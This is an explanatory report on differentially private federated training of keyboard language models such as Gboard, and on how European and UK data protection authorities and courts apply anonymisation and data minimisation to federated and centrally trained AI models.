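*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) adapted federated averaging to provide user-level privacy. A round has three additional steps:

1. Each phone clips its update $\Delta_k$ to a maximum length $C$ by multiplying it by $\min(1, C / \lVert \Delta_k \rVert)$.
2. The server adds up the clipped updates.
3. The server adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the sum, then divides by the number of phones.

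If the cap is 1, an update of (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An update of length 0.5 stays as it is. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' version, the server takes a plain average, so a phone with more examples no longer gets more weight.

Clipping limits how far one user can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The noise on the sum depends on the cap, not on the number of users, so its effect on the average shrinks as more users take part. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 10. With 100 users, the noise in the average is 10/100 = 0.1. With 10,000 users, it is 10/10,000 = 0.001. If the users' average contribution is 0.05, the noise is twice the size of that contribution in the first case and 2% of it in the second.

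Google often reports privacy loss as $\rho$, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). For one round of this kind,

$$\rho = \frac{C^2}{2\sigma^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

The second formula gives a valid $\varepsilon$ for any chosen $\delta$, though tighter conversions exist. In the example, $\rho$ is 1/200 = 0.005, and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.68 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. If the server draws fresh noise each round, the values of $\rho$ for the rounds a person joins add up, so joining eight rounds gives a total $\rho$ eight times as large as joining one.

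### Why anonymisation needs more people

If the provider requires the same accuracy for any number of users, with noise of 0.001 in the average, the guarantee for one round depends heavily on how many people take part.

| Users | Noise the provider can add to the sum | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.68 |

Drawing the same number of phones per round from a larger pool can strengthen the privacy guarantee, because each person is less likely to take part in any one round. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a Spanish Gboard model for 2,000 rounds with 20,000 phones per round. They calculated that $\varepsilon$ would be at most 9.86 if the server had drawn those phones at random from a pool of 2 million, and at most 3.27 with a pool of 10 million.

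This need for more people conflicts with the aim of collecting data from as few as possible. For a given accuracy, a provider that wants to limit what the finished model can reveal about each person has to handle data from many more people. The extra people are arguably necessary if the stated purpose is an accurate model that reveals little about anyone, but they are harder to justify if the purpose is accuracy alone, since fewer people might be enough.

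This trade-off is hardest for speakers of less common languages, because their keyboard models are trained on data from fewer users. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to maintain accuracy when the population was small. One remedy is to train the model on public text first, so that it has less to learn from users. With this pre-training and other tuning, an English model with $\rho = 1.31$ performed almost as well as the earlier model trained without differential privacy.

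Anonymisation can also lead a company to use data it had not used before. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that privacy rules such as the GDPR had restricted the developers of Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard to typing data from 2018 or earlier. With differential privacy, they began training on more recent data.

Minimisation can also make a guarantee harder to prove. The calculation for the Spanish model assumes that the server picks phones at random from a population of known size. In practice, the server can detect only the phones that connect to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated the population at 4 million but declined to claim a particular $\varepsilon$. Google later adopted DP-FTRL, a method that does not need random selection. It coordinates the noise across rounds and limits how often a phone can contribute, for example to once every six days.

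### Who adds the noise

The phones can add the noise instead of the server. In local differential privacy, each phone adds enough noise to protect its own update. In distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. The table continues the example with 10,000 users and a cap of 1.

| Approach | Noise added | Noise in the average | What people must trust |
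|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 10, once, by the server | 0.001 | The server to protect updates and add the noise |
| Local | 10, by each phone | 0.1 | Only the software on their own phone |
| Distributed | 0.1, by each phone | 0.001 | The aggregation protocol, and enough other phones to add their share |

Independent noise from different phones partly cancels, so the noise in a sum grows with the square root of the number of phones. With the local approach, the sum has noise of 10 × 100 = 1,000, and the average is 100 times noisier than with the central approach. The provider would need 100 million users to reduce the noise in the local average to 0.001. Local noise requires the least trust, but it needs data from far more people to reach the same accuracy.

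The distributed approach matches central accuracy in this calculation, but it is harder to run. If 10% of the phones drop out after the others have set their noise, the noise on the sum falls from 10 to about 9.5, so the phones have to allow for dropouts in advance. Phones also cannot coordinate their noise across rounds as easily as a server can. Google used this approach for Android's smart text selection. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google relied on canary tests.

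Providers can combine approaches, as Google did in June 2023 when it launched an English next-word model that used DP-FTRL on the server with secure aggregation and a little noise from each phone. Its $\rho$ was 0.25, down from 1.31 for the previous model, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to better pre-training and stricter limits on participation, among other changes. The formal guarantee for the released model still depended on the server adding its noise honestly. Trusted hardware addresses this by letting outsiders check the program that adds the noise.

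### Gboard's guarantees

Google released its first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022. By 2024 it had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy. Daly and colleagues report values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69, at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that $\varepsilon$ for the model used in Spain fell from 8.9 to 5.37, strengthening its privacy guarantee.

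An attacker might want to know whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If we ignore the tiny $\delta$, access to the model can multiply the attacker's odds that it was by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The table shows the effect on an attacker who initially puts the chance at 1 in 1,000.

| $\varepsilon$ | Odds multiply by at most | Attacker's confidence afterwards, at most |
|---|---|---|
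| 0.994 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5.37 | 215 | 17.7% |
| 13.69 | About 880,000 | 99.9% |

The lowest figure is a strong guarantee, but the highest rules out almost nothing, because it would allow an attacker to go from a faint suspicion to near certainty. These are worst-case limits, which hold even if the attacker knows everyone else's data and has unlimited computing power. A model with a high $\varepsilon$ may reveal far less than the limit allows, but the guarantee does not establish that.

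The newest figures are from September 2026, when Daly, Xiao and colleagues reported $\rho = 0.215$ for an English model trained with the system Google built on trusted hardware, compared with 0.641 for the model in use. They do not give $\varepsilon$, but converting from $\rho$ gives about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. An attacker's odds could therefore grow by a factor of roughly 100 with the new model, compared with 4,000 with the old one. This is a substantial improvement, but the guarantee is still much weaker than the best Google had reported by 2024.

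### What tests add to the guarantee

Canary tests suggest that leaks are often much smaller than the formal limits allow. While training the Spanish model, Ramaswamy and colleagues added to the real phones 189 simulated ones carrying 27 canaries, three for each combination in the table. They then gave the model the first two words of each canary and checked whether the full phrase was among its five most likely completions.

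| Phones sharing the canary | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The model did not complete any canary that was on only one phone, even when that phone held nothing else. The test was demanding because each simulated phone joined about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, 10 to 100 times as many as a real phone would. However, one of the single-phone canaries ranked about 1,600th among two million random phrases, so the model had probably retained a trace of it. The researchers ran the test only once. They also had no comparison model trained without clipping and noise, so the result does not show how much either contributed to it.

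The earlier simulation tested clipping with and without noise. Clipping alone reduced the number of canaries that the federated model ranked first from 26 to 11, and accuracy fell from 24.5% to 24.0%. With noise added, giving $\varepsilon = 18.8$, the model ranked 12 canaries first and accuracy fell to 23.3%. Thakkar and colleagues also trained a model with clipping and noise for a tenth as long, which strengthened the guarantee to $\varepsilon = 5.6$. It ranked no canaries first, but the same was true of a model trained for the shorter time with clipping and no noise, and both were only about 21% accurate. Clipping and shorter training therefore explain most of the reduction in that test.

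Noise mattered more in Noor and colleagues' experiment with larger models. With clipping alone, an attacker could still recover at least half of the details that appeared 50 times from three of the four models. With both clipping and noise, at $\varepsilon = 5$, the attacker recovered nothing from any model. The privacy guarantee was example-level, so the formal limit for a detail that appeared 50 times was $\varepsilon = 250$, which guarantees no meaningful protection. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

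### Synthetic text

A provider can also use private data to generate artificial text and train its models on that text instead of on what people typed. If the process that generates the text is differentially private, the text carries the same guarantee. Engineers can read it to help with debugging, keep it, and train any number of models on it with no further privacy loss, as long as they do not go back to the original data.

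One method trains a language model on the private text with clipping and noise, then uses it to generate new text. Another, private evolution, starts with sentences from a model with no access to the private text. Each person's data counts as a vote for the sentence it most resembles, the provider adds noise to the vote counts, and the model generates variations on the sentences with the highest noisy counts. *MAPLE* (2026) belongs to this line of work.

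Suppose each person has one vote and the noise on each count is 10. A sentence with 4,000 votes clearly wins, while a sentence that resembles only one person's message gets a single vote, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. This protects the person who wrote the message, but it also tends to remove rare dialects and new slang. The method still handles private data, because a program has to read people's text to cast the votes.

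Google uses synthetic text for Gboard. According to thenote.app's *Synthetic and federated*, a summary of a Google post, a large model trained on public data generates text that imitates what people type on phones. Google trains smaller models on this text before federated training with differential privacy. Because the text is generated without users' typing, it needs no noise to protect Gboard users. It supplements training on user data rather than replacing it.

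Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that early keyboard experiments with large models could not yet match private training on what users type. In 2026, Google's researchers listed synthetic data among other possible uses of their trusted-hardware system.

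## How data protection authorities read federated learning

European data protection authorities accept that federated learning can help a provider minimise data, but they do not exempt federated systems from data protection law. A provider still has to work out whether the updates it receives are personal data and who is legally responsible for training that happens on a user's phone.

### Less data transferred, the same data processed

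The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) wrote the briefing *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025). It describes the technology and its legal implications, and the EDPS states that the briefing is not a policy position.

The two authorities write that federated learning "may contribute" to data minimisation, because participants send parameters or updates instead of whole datasets. In a footnote they add that devices still process personal data, and that the method "does not influence the amount of training data to be used locally".

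Suppose a keyboard company wants to train a model on 200 messages from each of 1,000 people. The table compares that plan with some alternatives.

| Design | Messages the company receives | Messages processed |
|---|---|---|
| Central, 1,000 people | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Federated, 1,000 people | 0 | 200,000 |
| Federated, 1,000 people, 50 messages each | 0 | 50,000 |
| Federated, 1 million people | 0 | 200 million |

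Using a message to compute an update is processing, whichever machine does it. Moving from the first design to the second therefore reduces what the company receives but not what it processes. Only the third design reduces both. In the fourth, the company still receives no messages but processes a thousand times as many as in the central design. It might be tempted to process more because it no longer has to store the messages or worry about someone stealing them from its servers.

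Federated learning can also make it harder to leave out data that the model doesn't need. The EDPS and AEPD note that a central developer can compare records from different sources and discard those of poor quality, which are unnecessary for training. Nobody can compare records across phones this way without seeing the data on them. The authorities suggest that the server could collect statistics from clients about their data, or test whether each client's update improves the model. Collecting statistics requires clients to disclose more about their data, and testing updates requires the server to have access to each one separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

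In central training, the developer has to assess whether the finished model contains personal data. In federated learning, the provider must also assess the updates that devices send, and the authorities want it to do so when designing the system. They propose testing whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates. They expect reconstruction to be difficult, and in most cases perhaps impossible, but warn providers not to assume that updates are anonymous. Later attacks suggest that this expectation holds better for image classifiers than for models trained on text or tables of measurements.

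Some of the other benefits they list are less certain. They write that federated learning simplifies consent and should ideally make it easier for people to verify how a provider uses their data. A phone's owner may have more control over the messages stored on it, but cannot check what an ordinary server does with an update.

### The AI Act and guidance in Britain and France

Recital 69 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the same approach without naming federated learning. It lists measures that AI providers may take to comply with data minimisation and data protection by design. These include anonymisation, encryption and technology that allows "algorithms to be brought to the data", so that developers can train a system without copying raw data or passing it between parties.

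A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create obligations, so this one does not require federated training or make it sufficient. The Act's data governance rules still apply. They require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for errors and possible bias, which is harder when no one can see all of it.

In the *Federated learning* chapter of *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "minimising the personal information processed during a model's training phase" among the method's benefits. This seems to contradict the European footnote because the two regulators count different machines. The server processes less personal information in a federated system, but the phones and the server together may process just as much, so a company responsible for both cannot rely on the server's count alone.

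The ICO also warns that updates may expose private information and advises organisations to combine federated learning with other protections, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy. Its guidance is under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act has changed British law.

In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the ICO recommends a data protection impact assessment, which identifies risks to people and ways to reduce them. It also recommends a motivated intruder test at each stage of the data's life. In this test, an organisation asks whether a reasonably competent person who set out to identify someone could succeed.

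An outsider of this kind does not represent the provider well, because the provider runs the server and knows the model. But the ICO tells organisations to consider the means available to every party involved. Its list of risks includes an attacker who observes the model changing over time, sees a single client's update or manipulates the model, so it covers both honest-but-curious and malicious servers.

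France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave legal and technical support to a project by Lille University Hospital and the research institute Inria on federated learning across several health data warehouses, according to the CNIL's *Digital health and EdTech*. Aurélien Bellet, a researcher whose team works with the CNIL and several French hospitals, says in the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection* that federated learning is part of the solution but often not enough to guarantee confidentiality.

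The CNIL has also published how-to sheets on developing AI with personal data. According to its *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024), the recommendations are not binding, and controllers may depart from them if they can justify their choices.

### When data counts as personal

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so its minimisation principle does not limit what the provider does with an update that is anonymous to the provider. Whether an update is anonymous depends on whether the provider could identify the person behind it.

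The EU's Court of Justice clarified the test in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code that only the SRB could match to a person. Five complaints followed because the SRB had not told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

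The EDPS argued that coded data of this kind is always personal data, for everyone, as long as someone holds the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if it met two conditions:

- Deloitte could not undo the protection.
- It could not identify the authors in some other way, for example by checking the comments against other information.

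The Court explained that a way of identifying someone does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, which may be because the law forbids using it or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money or labour.

Under the ruling, a controller still has duties when it codes data and sends it elsewhere. If the recipient passes the data on to someone who may be able to identify the people concerned, the data is personal for that transfer and for the new recipient's use of it. The SRB also had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. A controller's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, so the Court assessed identifiability at that time and from the SRB's point of view.

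Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case arose under the regulation that governs EU institutions, but the Court interprets its definitions the same way as the GDPR's. The Court sent the dispute back to the EU's General Court, and Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court* reports that both parties then withdrew. The courts therefore never decided whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

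The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, turned the case law into a practical test in the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Identifying a person does not require a name. It means distinguishing someone from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The draft sets three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of values that belongs to one person.
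- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to other information about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not have shown.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, while data that fails one may still be anonymous but needs further analysis. To test for inference, a controller can produce the result with and without one person's records and check whether an inference about that person works only when the records are included. Differential privacy limits how much one person's records can change the result.

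The EDPB says that, depending on the circumstances, a controller may have to consider whether rogue employees, criminals or intelligence agencies might try to identify people. The controller should not rely on a lack of motive, since motives are hard to prove and can change. A contractual ban on identification does not count as a legal prohibition. The board also expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper.

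The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB, and the board has yet to publish a final version. The definition of personal data might also change. In July the law firm SKW Schwarz noted that EU negotiators had discussed it in talks on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

### Four kinds of upload

The judgment concerned written comments, and the EDPB's draft is about anonymisation in general, so neither settles the status of a federated update. The table's middle column gives principles from the draft, and the last column is reasoning about how they would apply to the provider that runs the server.

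| What the server receives | Principle in the draft | Likely status for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A plain update | Detailed records about one person are easier to trace | Usually personal data |
| A masked update | Encryption can support anonymisation if the holder has no realistic way to reverse it | Probably anonymous, if the provider cannot remove the mask |
| A sum over 1,000 clients | Totals are harder to trace, but some reveal individuals | Often anonymous, subject to testing |
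| An upload only a TEE can read | A party can be a controller without access to the data | Probably personal data |

A plain update, a list of a million numbers computed from one person's messages, is almost certainly unique, so it fails the first criterion. The provider then has to ask whether it could connect the update to someone. The update arrives from an IP address, which the EDPB gives as an example of an identifier. The provider can discard the address, but gradient inversion might still recover a message containing the sender's name. Deleting the update a few minutes later shortens the period of risk, but the provider still holds the same data until then.

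If the provider replied that its staff never analyse individual updates, it would be arguing partly from motivation, and an internal rule is weaker than a legal prohibition. It would have a better case if it removed all identifiers and used a model that resists known attacks. Even then, it would have to consider every participant, because under the draft an attack can succeed by identifying a single person.

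The draft excludes lucky guesses. In one of its examples, someone infers the salaries of all an organisation's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so this does not count as identification. By the same reasoning, a blurred reconstruction that an attacker cannot distinguish from a wrong one may not count either. But some attacks on updates check each result against the gradient, so the attacker can tell which reconstructions are correct.

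Under secure aggregation, a server that follows the protocol receives masked updates, which look like random numbers. The Court's first condition was that the recipient cannot undo the protection. Whether a provider meets this condition depends on the system's design, for instance on whether the provider controls the registry of keys and could fill a group with fake phones.

A provider that could do this might still point out that the attack would be illegal. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not, which could include weak enforcement or similar past breaches. An independent key registry would give the provider a stronger argument than a promise not to carry out the attack.

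The answer may be different for hospitals that train a model together. Each hospital has its patients' records and knows its own masks, so its masked update remains personal data for the hospital, just as the coded comments did for the SRB. If the hospitals hire a cloud company to add up the updates for them, the EDPB would assess the data from the hospitals' perspective, so the company would be handling personal data even though it cannot read it. This rule prevents controllers from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing their work.

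The EDPB considers averages and other aggregates generally less vulnerable, depending on how much data they combine, but it recognises that subtracting one total from another can reveal one person's data. In one of its examples, anyone who knows the total salary of a company's six engineers and the total for five of them can work out what the sixth earns. Two sums of updates from almost the same phones create a similar risk.

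Summing updates over a large group does not ensure anonymity either. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so one phone whose update dominates the sum could make the whole sum personal data. A provider that uses differential privacy could cite the formal guarantee as evidence, but would still have to argue that its value of $\varepsilon$ makes the risk insignificant.

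The draft also covers membership inference, giving the example of someone inferring that Alex belongs to a rowing club because Alex's data is in a dataset about its members. Knowing that someone took part in training reveals far more about them if the model is for cancer patients than if it is for a popular keyboard, so the same kind of sum could be personal data in one system and harmless in another.

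**An upload only a TEE can read.** The provider stores encrypted messages and, like Deloitte, has no key. But another organisation held the key in Deloitte's case, whereas this provider writes the access policy and may own the machine that holds the keys. Its employees could get close enough to attempt a physical attack.

The provider's role matters even if the hardware is perfectly secure. The EDPB says there is no need to assess data from the perspective of an organisation that cannot "access or process the data" and has no meaningful connection to anyone who can. A provider that uploads messages for training does process them, using a program it chose for a purpose it set. On this reasoning, encryption is a strong safeguard for personal data, but the provider remains responsible for that data.

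### Who is the controller on a person's own phone

Even if the server receives only anonymous sums, the phones have processed personal data to produce them. The controller is whoever decides why and how that data is processed. In a system like Gboard's, the provider chooses the model, the training task, the kind of examples and the conditions under which a phone trains. The phone's owner may be able to opt out but has no other say. The provider is therefore probably the controller for the training on the phone, although it never receives the messages.

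The EDPB's draft cites *Wirtschaftsakademie*, a 2018 judgment, for the point that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data. The EU Court of Justice held that an organisation running a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting visitors' data, even though the organisation received only anonymous statistics about them. A federated provider that sees only totals is in a similar position, but has more control because it designs the processing itself.

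The GDPR exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, such as texting a friend. Training a company's model on those messages is not a household purpose. According to Recital 18, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing.

The EDPS and AEPD conclude that decentralised training does not exempt AI providers from data protection law, and that local processing needs a valid legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and security.

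When hospitals train a model together, each is normally the controller of its own patients' records. If they jointly decide on the purpose and design of the training, they may become joint controllers. A company that only runs the server on their instructions is a processor.

### Legal basis, information and the right to object

A company could ask people to consent to training on their phones, or it could rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis covered by the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final on 10 November 2026. To use this basis, the controller must have a legitimate interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

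Federated learning matters most for the second condition. A controller fails this condition if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively while restricting people's rights less. If federated training produces an equally good keyboard model, a company will find it hard to argue that it needs a central copy of everyone's messages. In Google's tests, federated keyboard models did at least as well as centrally trained ones, which would weaken the company's argument.

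A federated provider has to pass the same test. If a model trained on public or synthetic text worked just as well, the provider would not need to train on people's messages, even on their own phones.

Early aggregation and deletion help with the third condition. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB says that immediately anonymising data and deleting the original can count in the controller's favour. A federated learning provider could rely on this when it combines updates and deletes them, if the resulting total is anonymous. The EDPB also states in the draft that anonymisation is itself processing and needs a legal basis, so a provider cannot justify the training simply by pointing to its anonymous result.

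A legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing sensitive data, such as health information. The processing also requires an exemption under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent. This requirement is difficult for a keyboard provider, because it cannot see which messages mention an illness and so cannot easily exclude them. Filtering on the phone might help, though the filter would also have to process the messages.

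The EU's ePrivacy Directive may impose a separate requirement. It generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. Improving a future version of a keyboard is arguably not necessary for typing a message today.

Providers also need to tell people that the training takes place. The SRB judgment suggests that this duty applies from the start, even if the provider's server will later be unable to identify anyone. The EDPS and AEPD add that providers should tell people about the risk of reconstruction. The EDPB warns against calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable, which would rule out some phrases companies often use in privacy notices.

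People who have consented can withdraw their consent. If the provider relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object, and the provider must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Federated learning makes it easy to leave someone out of future rounds, because a setting on the phone can stop the training and the provider does not have to find the person's messages in a central database. Stopping the training does not remove the effects of earlier updates from the model.

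### Confidentiality and control

Legal and technical writers disagree about how far federated learning satisfies the minimisation principle. Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, say it fits naturally with the GDPR because people's original data stays where it is. They accept that model parameters can leak information and argue that providers should add other protections.

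In *Federated learning*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Koerner and LaLonde also argue that the method supports minimisation because it restricts direct access to personal data, uses only the data the model needs and discards updates immediately. Federated learning does not anonymise data, so they recommend differential privacy for that purpose.

Their point about access is sound, at least when federated learning is compared with a central database. But federated learning does not limit training to the data a model needs, as the European footnote makes clear. The third point holds only if the provider deletes the updates.

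Some supporters value federated learning partly because it lets them use more data. In a passage quoted in The Living Library's *Federated machine learning in data protection compliant research*, Brauneck and colleagues write that applying data protection law strictly shrinks medical training datasets and makes models worse. They see federated learning as a way around this problem. Using more patients' records might well improve diagnoses, and that purpose could justify it. But the system would then process more personal data than before, even though it shared less of it.

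Engineers have given little attention to minimisation apart from keeping data local. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2018 and 2025 and found none that focused mainly on minimisation and purpose limitation. The studies that did address the topic fell under two themes, one of which was on-device processing and federated learning. The review also found few systematic evaluations of minimisation in systems that do not keep data local.

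Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, raised a more basic objection in a 2020 Guardian article, *Privacy is not the problem with the Apple-Google contact-tracing toolkit*. The system that Apple and Google built for phones during the pandemic kept people's contacts confidential, and Veale had helped design a similar one. He was concerned that two companies could decide what billions of phones would and would not compute, and that confidentiality did nothing to limit this power.

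The objection applies to federated learning too. Suppose a phone maker uses it to train a model that recognises from people's messages when they are short of money. Secure aggregation works perfectly, and the finished model runs on each phone and chooses which adverts to show. Someone who writes to a friend about money trouble is then shown an advert for an expensive loan because of that message, even though the company never learns who saw the advert.

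Data protection law partly addresses Veale's objection. Under the EDPB's definition, information relates to a person if using it could lead to that person being treated differently, so the phone's prediction is personal data. If the company is the controller, it must have a lawful and specific purpose and treat people fairly. Minimisation adds little, because the company might use no more data than its purpose requires. Veale's objection is therefore strongest if companies can argue that they are not controllers because they never see the data.

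The law also gives people less control over a model than over their own data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank uses an anonymised dataset of past loans to assess a new applicant whose data was never in it. Making a prediction about the applicant does not turn the dataset into personal data. Similarly, someone who turns off training on their phone can keep their messages out of a model, but other people's messages may still be enough to train it, and the company may then use the model on the person who opted out.

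## How regulators and courts apply minimisation to centrally trained models

Developers train large language models on text written by millions of people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. European data protection authorities do not treat this as a breach of minimisation in itself, because the GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires and sets no maximum size for a dataset. Most disputes are therefore about how precisely a developer must describe its purpose, and how hard it must look for a way to achieve that purpose with less personal data.

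### Necessity in Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main European guidance on training AI models with personal data. Ireland's regulator asked for it in September 2024 because national authorities had no common position.

Private developers usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, so they have to show that they need the personal data. The EDPB asks whether the processing will achieve the purpose and whether there is a less intrusive way to achieve it. A developer has to compare the volume of data it plans to use with the alternatives reasonably available. If a model that involves no personal data could achieve the purpose, using personal data is unnecessary.

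How much data the minimisation test excludes depends on the model's purpose. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its washing machines can probably leave out strangers' social media posts. For a general-purpose assistant, almost any text might help with something, so the same test excludes much less. To limit this problem, the EDPB expects developers to explain what type of model they are building, what it should be able to do, and whatever they already know about how they will use or sell it.

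A purpose can also justify extra data. The EDPB accepts that a developer may process personal data to avoid bias and errors if the developer identifies this aim clearly and specifically as part of the purpose and cannot achieve it effectively with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data.

The EDPB says safeguards that make people harder to identify can also help a developer meet the necessity test, even if they fall short of anonymisation. This brings European practice a little closer to California's, where safeguards count towards proportionality, although safeguards do not establish why a developer needs a particular record.

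### How good an alternative has to be

The opinion refers to less intrusive alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". A strict reading of that phrase favours large datasets. In the earlier example, a model made slightly fewer errors with a million records than with 10,000. The smaller dataset is less effective on this reading, so the developer can argue that the other 990,000 records are necessary.

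A footnote in the same opinion quotes a less demanding standard from *Huber*, a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. Advocate General Poiares Maduro argued that an alternative only has to "perform adequately". If decentralised local registers met that standard, they were preferable even if the central register was more effective or convenient.

An advocate general's opinion does not bind the court, and the register was not a machine learning system. But the difference between the two standards matters for federated learning. Under the first, a developer could reject federated training because it made the model slightly worse, while the second would require the developer to accept a slightly worse model if it still served its purpose.

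### When a trained model is anonymous

The EDPB refuses to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous, and asks authorities to decide case by case. For each person in the training data, two risks must be insignificant:

- that someone could extract the person's data from the model directly
- that the model would produce the data in reply to a query, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it

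Filtering a model's answers reduces the second risk but does little about the first, because anyone with the parameters can run the model without the filter. A model that anyone can download therefore needs tougher testing than one only a company's employees can reach. Some models fail by design, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate that person's voice.

Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. The developer also has to document its work. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

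Authorities treat minimisation as evidence in this assessment. They look at how the developer selected its sources, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, what it filtered out before training, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. A developer that collected far too much data can still produce an anonymous model.

According to the EDPB, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach should not affect it. Authorities may still penalise the developer for the training. They can also order the developer to erase the data it processed unlawfully and, if proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

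### What France and the EU's own supervisor add

France's CNIL also accepts large training sets. According to *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*, by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025), the CNIL's position is that a developer must estimate accurately how much data it needs, keep that amount proportionate to the purpose, and select and clean the data to avoid processing personal data unnecessarily. If several technical approaches would give the same result, the developer should choose the one that needs the least personal data and carries the lowest privacy risk. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded by the firm, more than 85 member companies and other organisations.

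CIPL also describes a case in which the CNIL refused a pharmaceutical company's request to process the medical records of all active patients at the medical centres participating in its prostate cancer study. Most of the patients did not have prostate cancer, and the CNIL considered collection on that scale disproportionate and unnecessary. The purpose was narrow enough for the regulator to tell which records were irrelevant, which is much harder with a general-purpose model.

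Guidance on AI risks from the EDPS (2025) breaks fairness, accuracy, minimisation and security down into specific risks and pairs each risk with technical measures. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions in its role as their data protection supervisor, not as an enforcer of the AI Act. According to CIPL, the EDPS has also advised that more data does not automatically make an AI system better, and that developers need good datasets, careful design and regular monitoring.

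### Collecting text from the web

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give the most detailed European advice on minimising a very large collection of data. The board adopted this draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026. It covers private organisations that train generative AI on data scraped from other people's websites, whether they scrape the data themselves, hire someone to do it or obtain an existing dataset. It does not cover a company's use of its own customers' data.

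The draft distinguishes targeted scraping, which follows criteria such as a language, a topic or a list of sites, from untargeted scraping, in which software follows every link it finds. Untargeted scraping can start from a short list of addresses and spread to a large part of the internet, so the developer may have little idea whose data it holds.

Like the CNIL, the EDPB says that minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, but it expects developers to assess what data they need before they start. The table lists its main measures and an inherent limitation of each.

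| When | Measure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Define precise collection criteria and list the data expected | A broad purpose supports broad criteria |
| Before collection | Consider synthetic data instead of personal data | It may lack the variety of real text |
| Before collection | Exclude types of site that typically hold sensitive data or data about vulnerable people, such as social networks used mainly by children | Similar data appears on ordinary sites |
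| Before collection | Exclude categories such as bank transactions and locations where unnecessary | This works only if the software can separate them |
| Before collection | Exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance in a robots.txt file | Other sites may have copied the same text |
| During and after collection | Filter out data with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers | Most personal information has no fixed format |
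| After collection | Anonymise or pseudonymise data, or replace it with synthetic data, where feasible | The developer has already collected the original |

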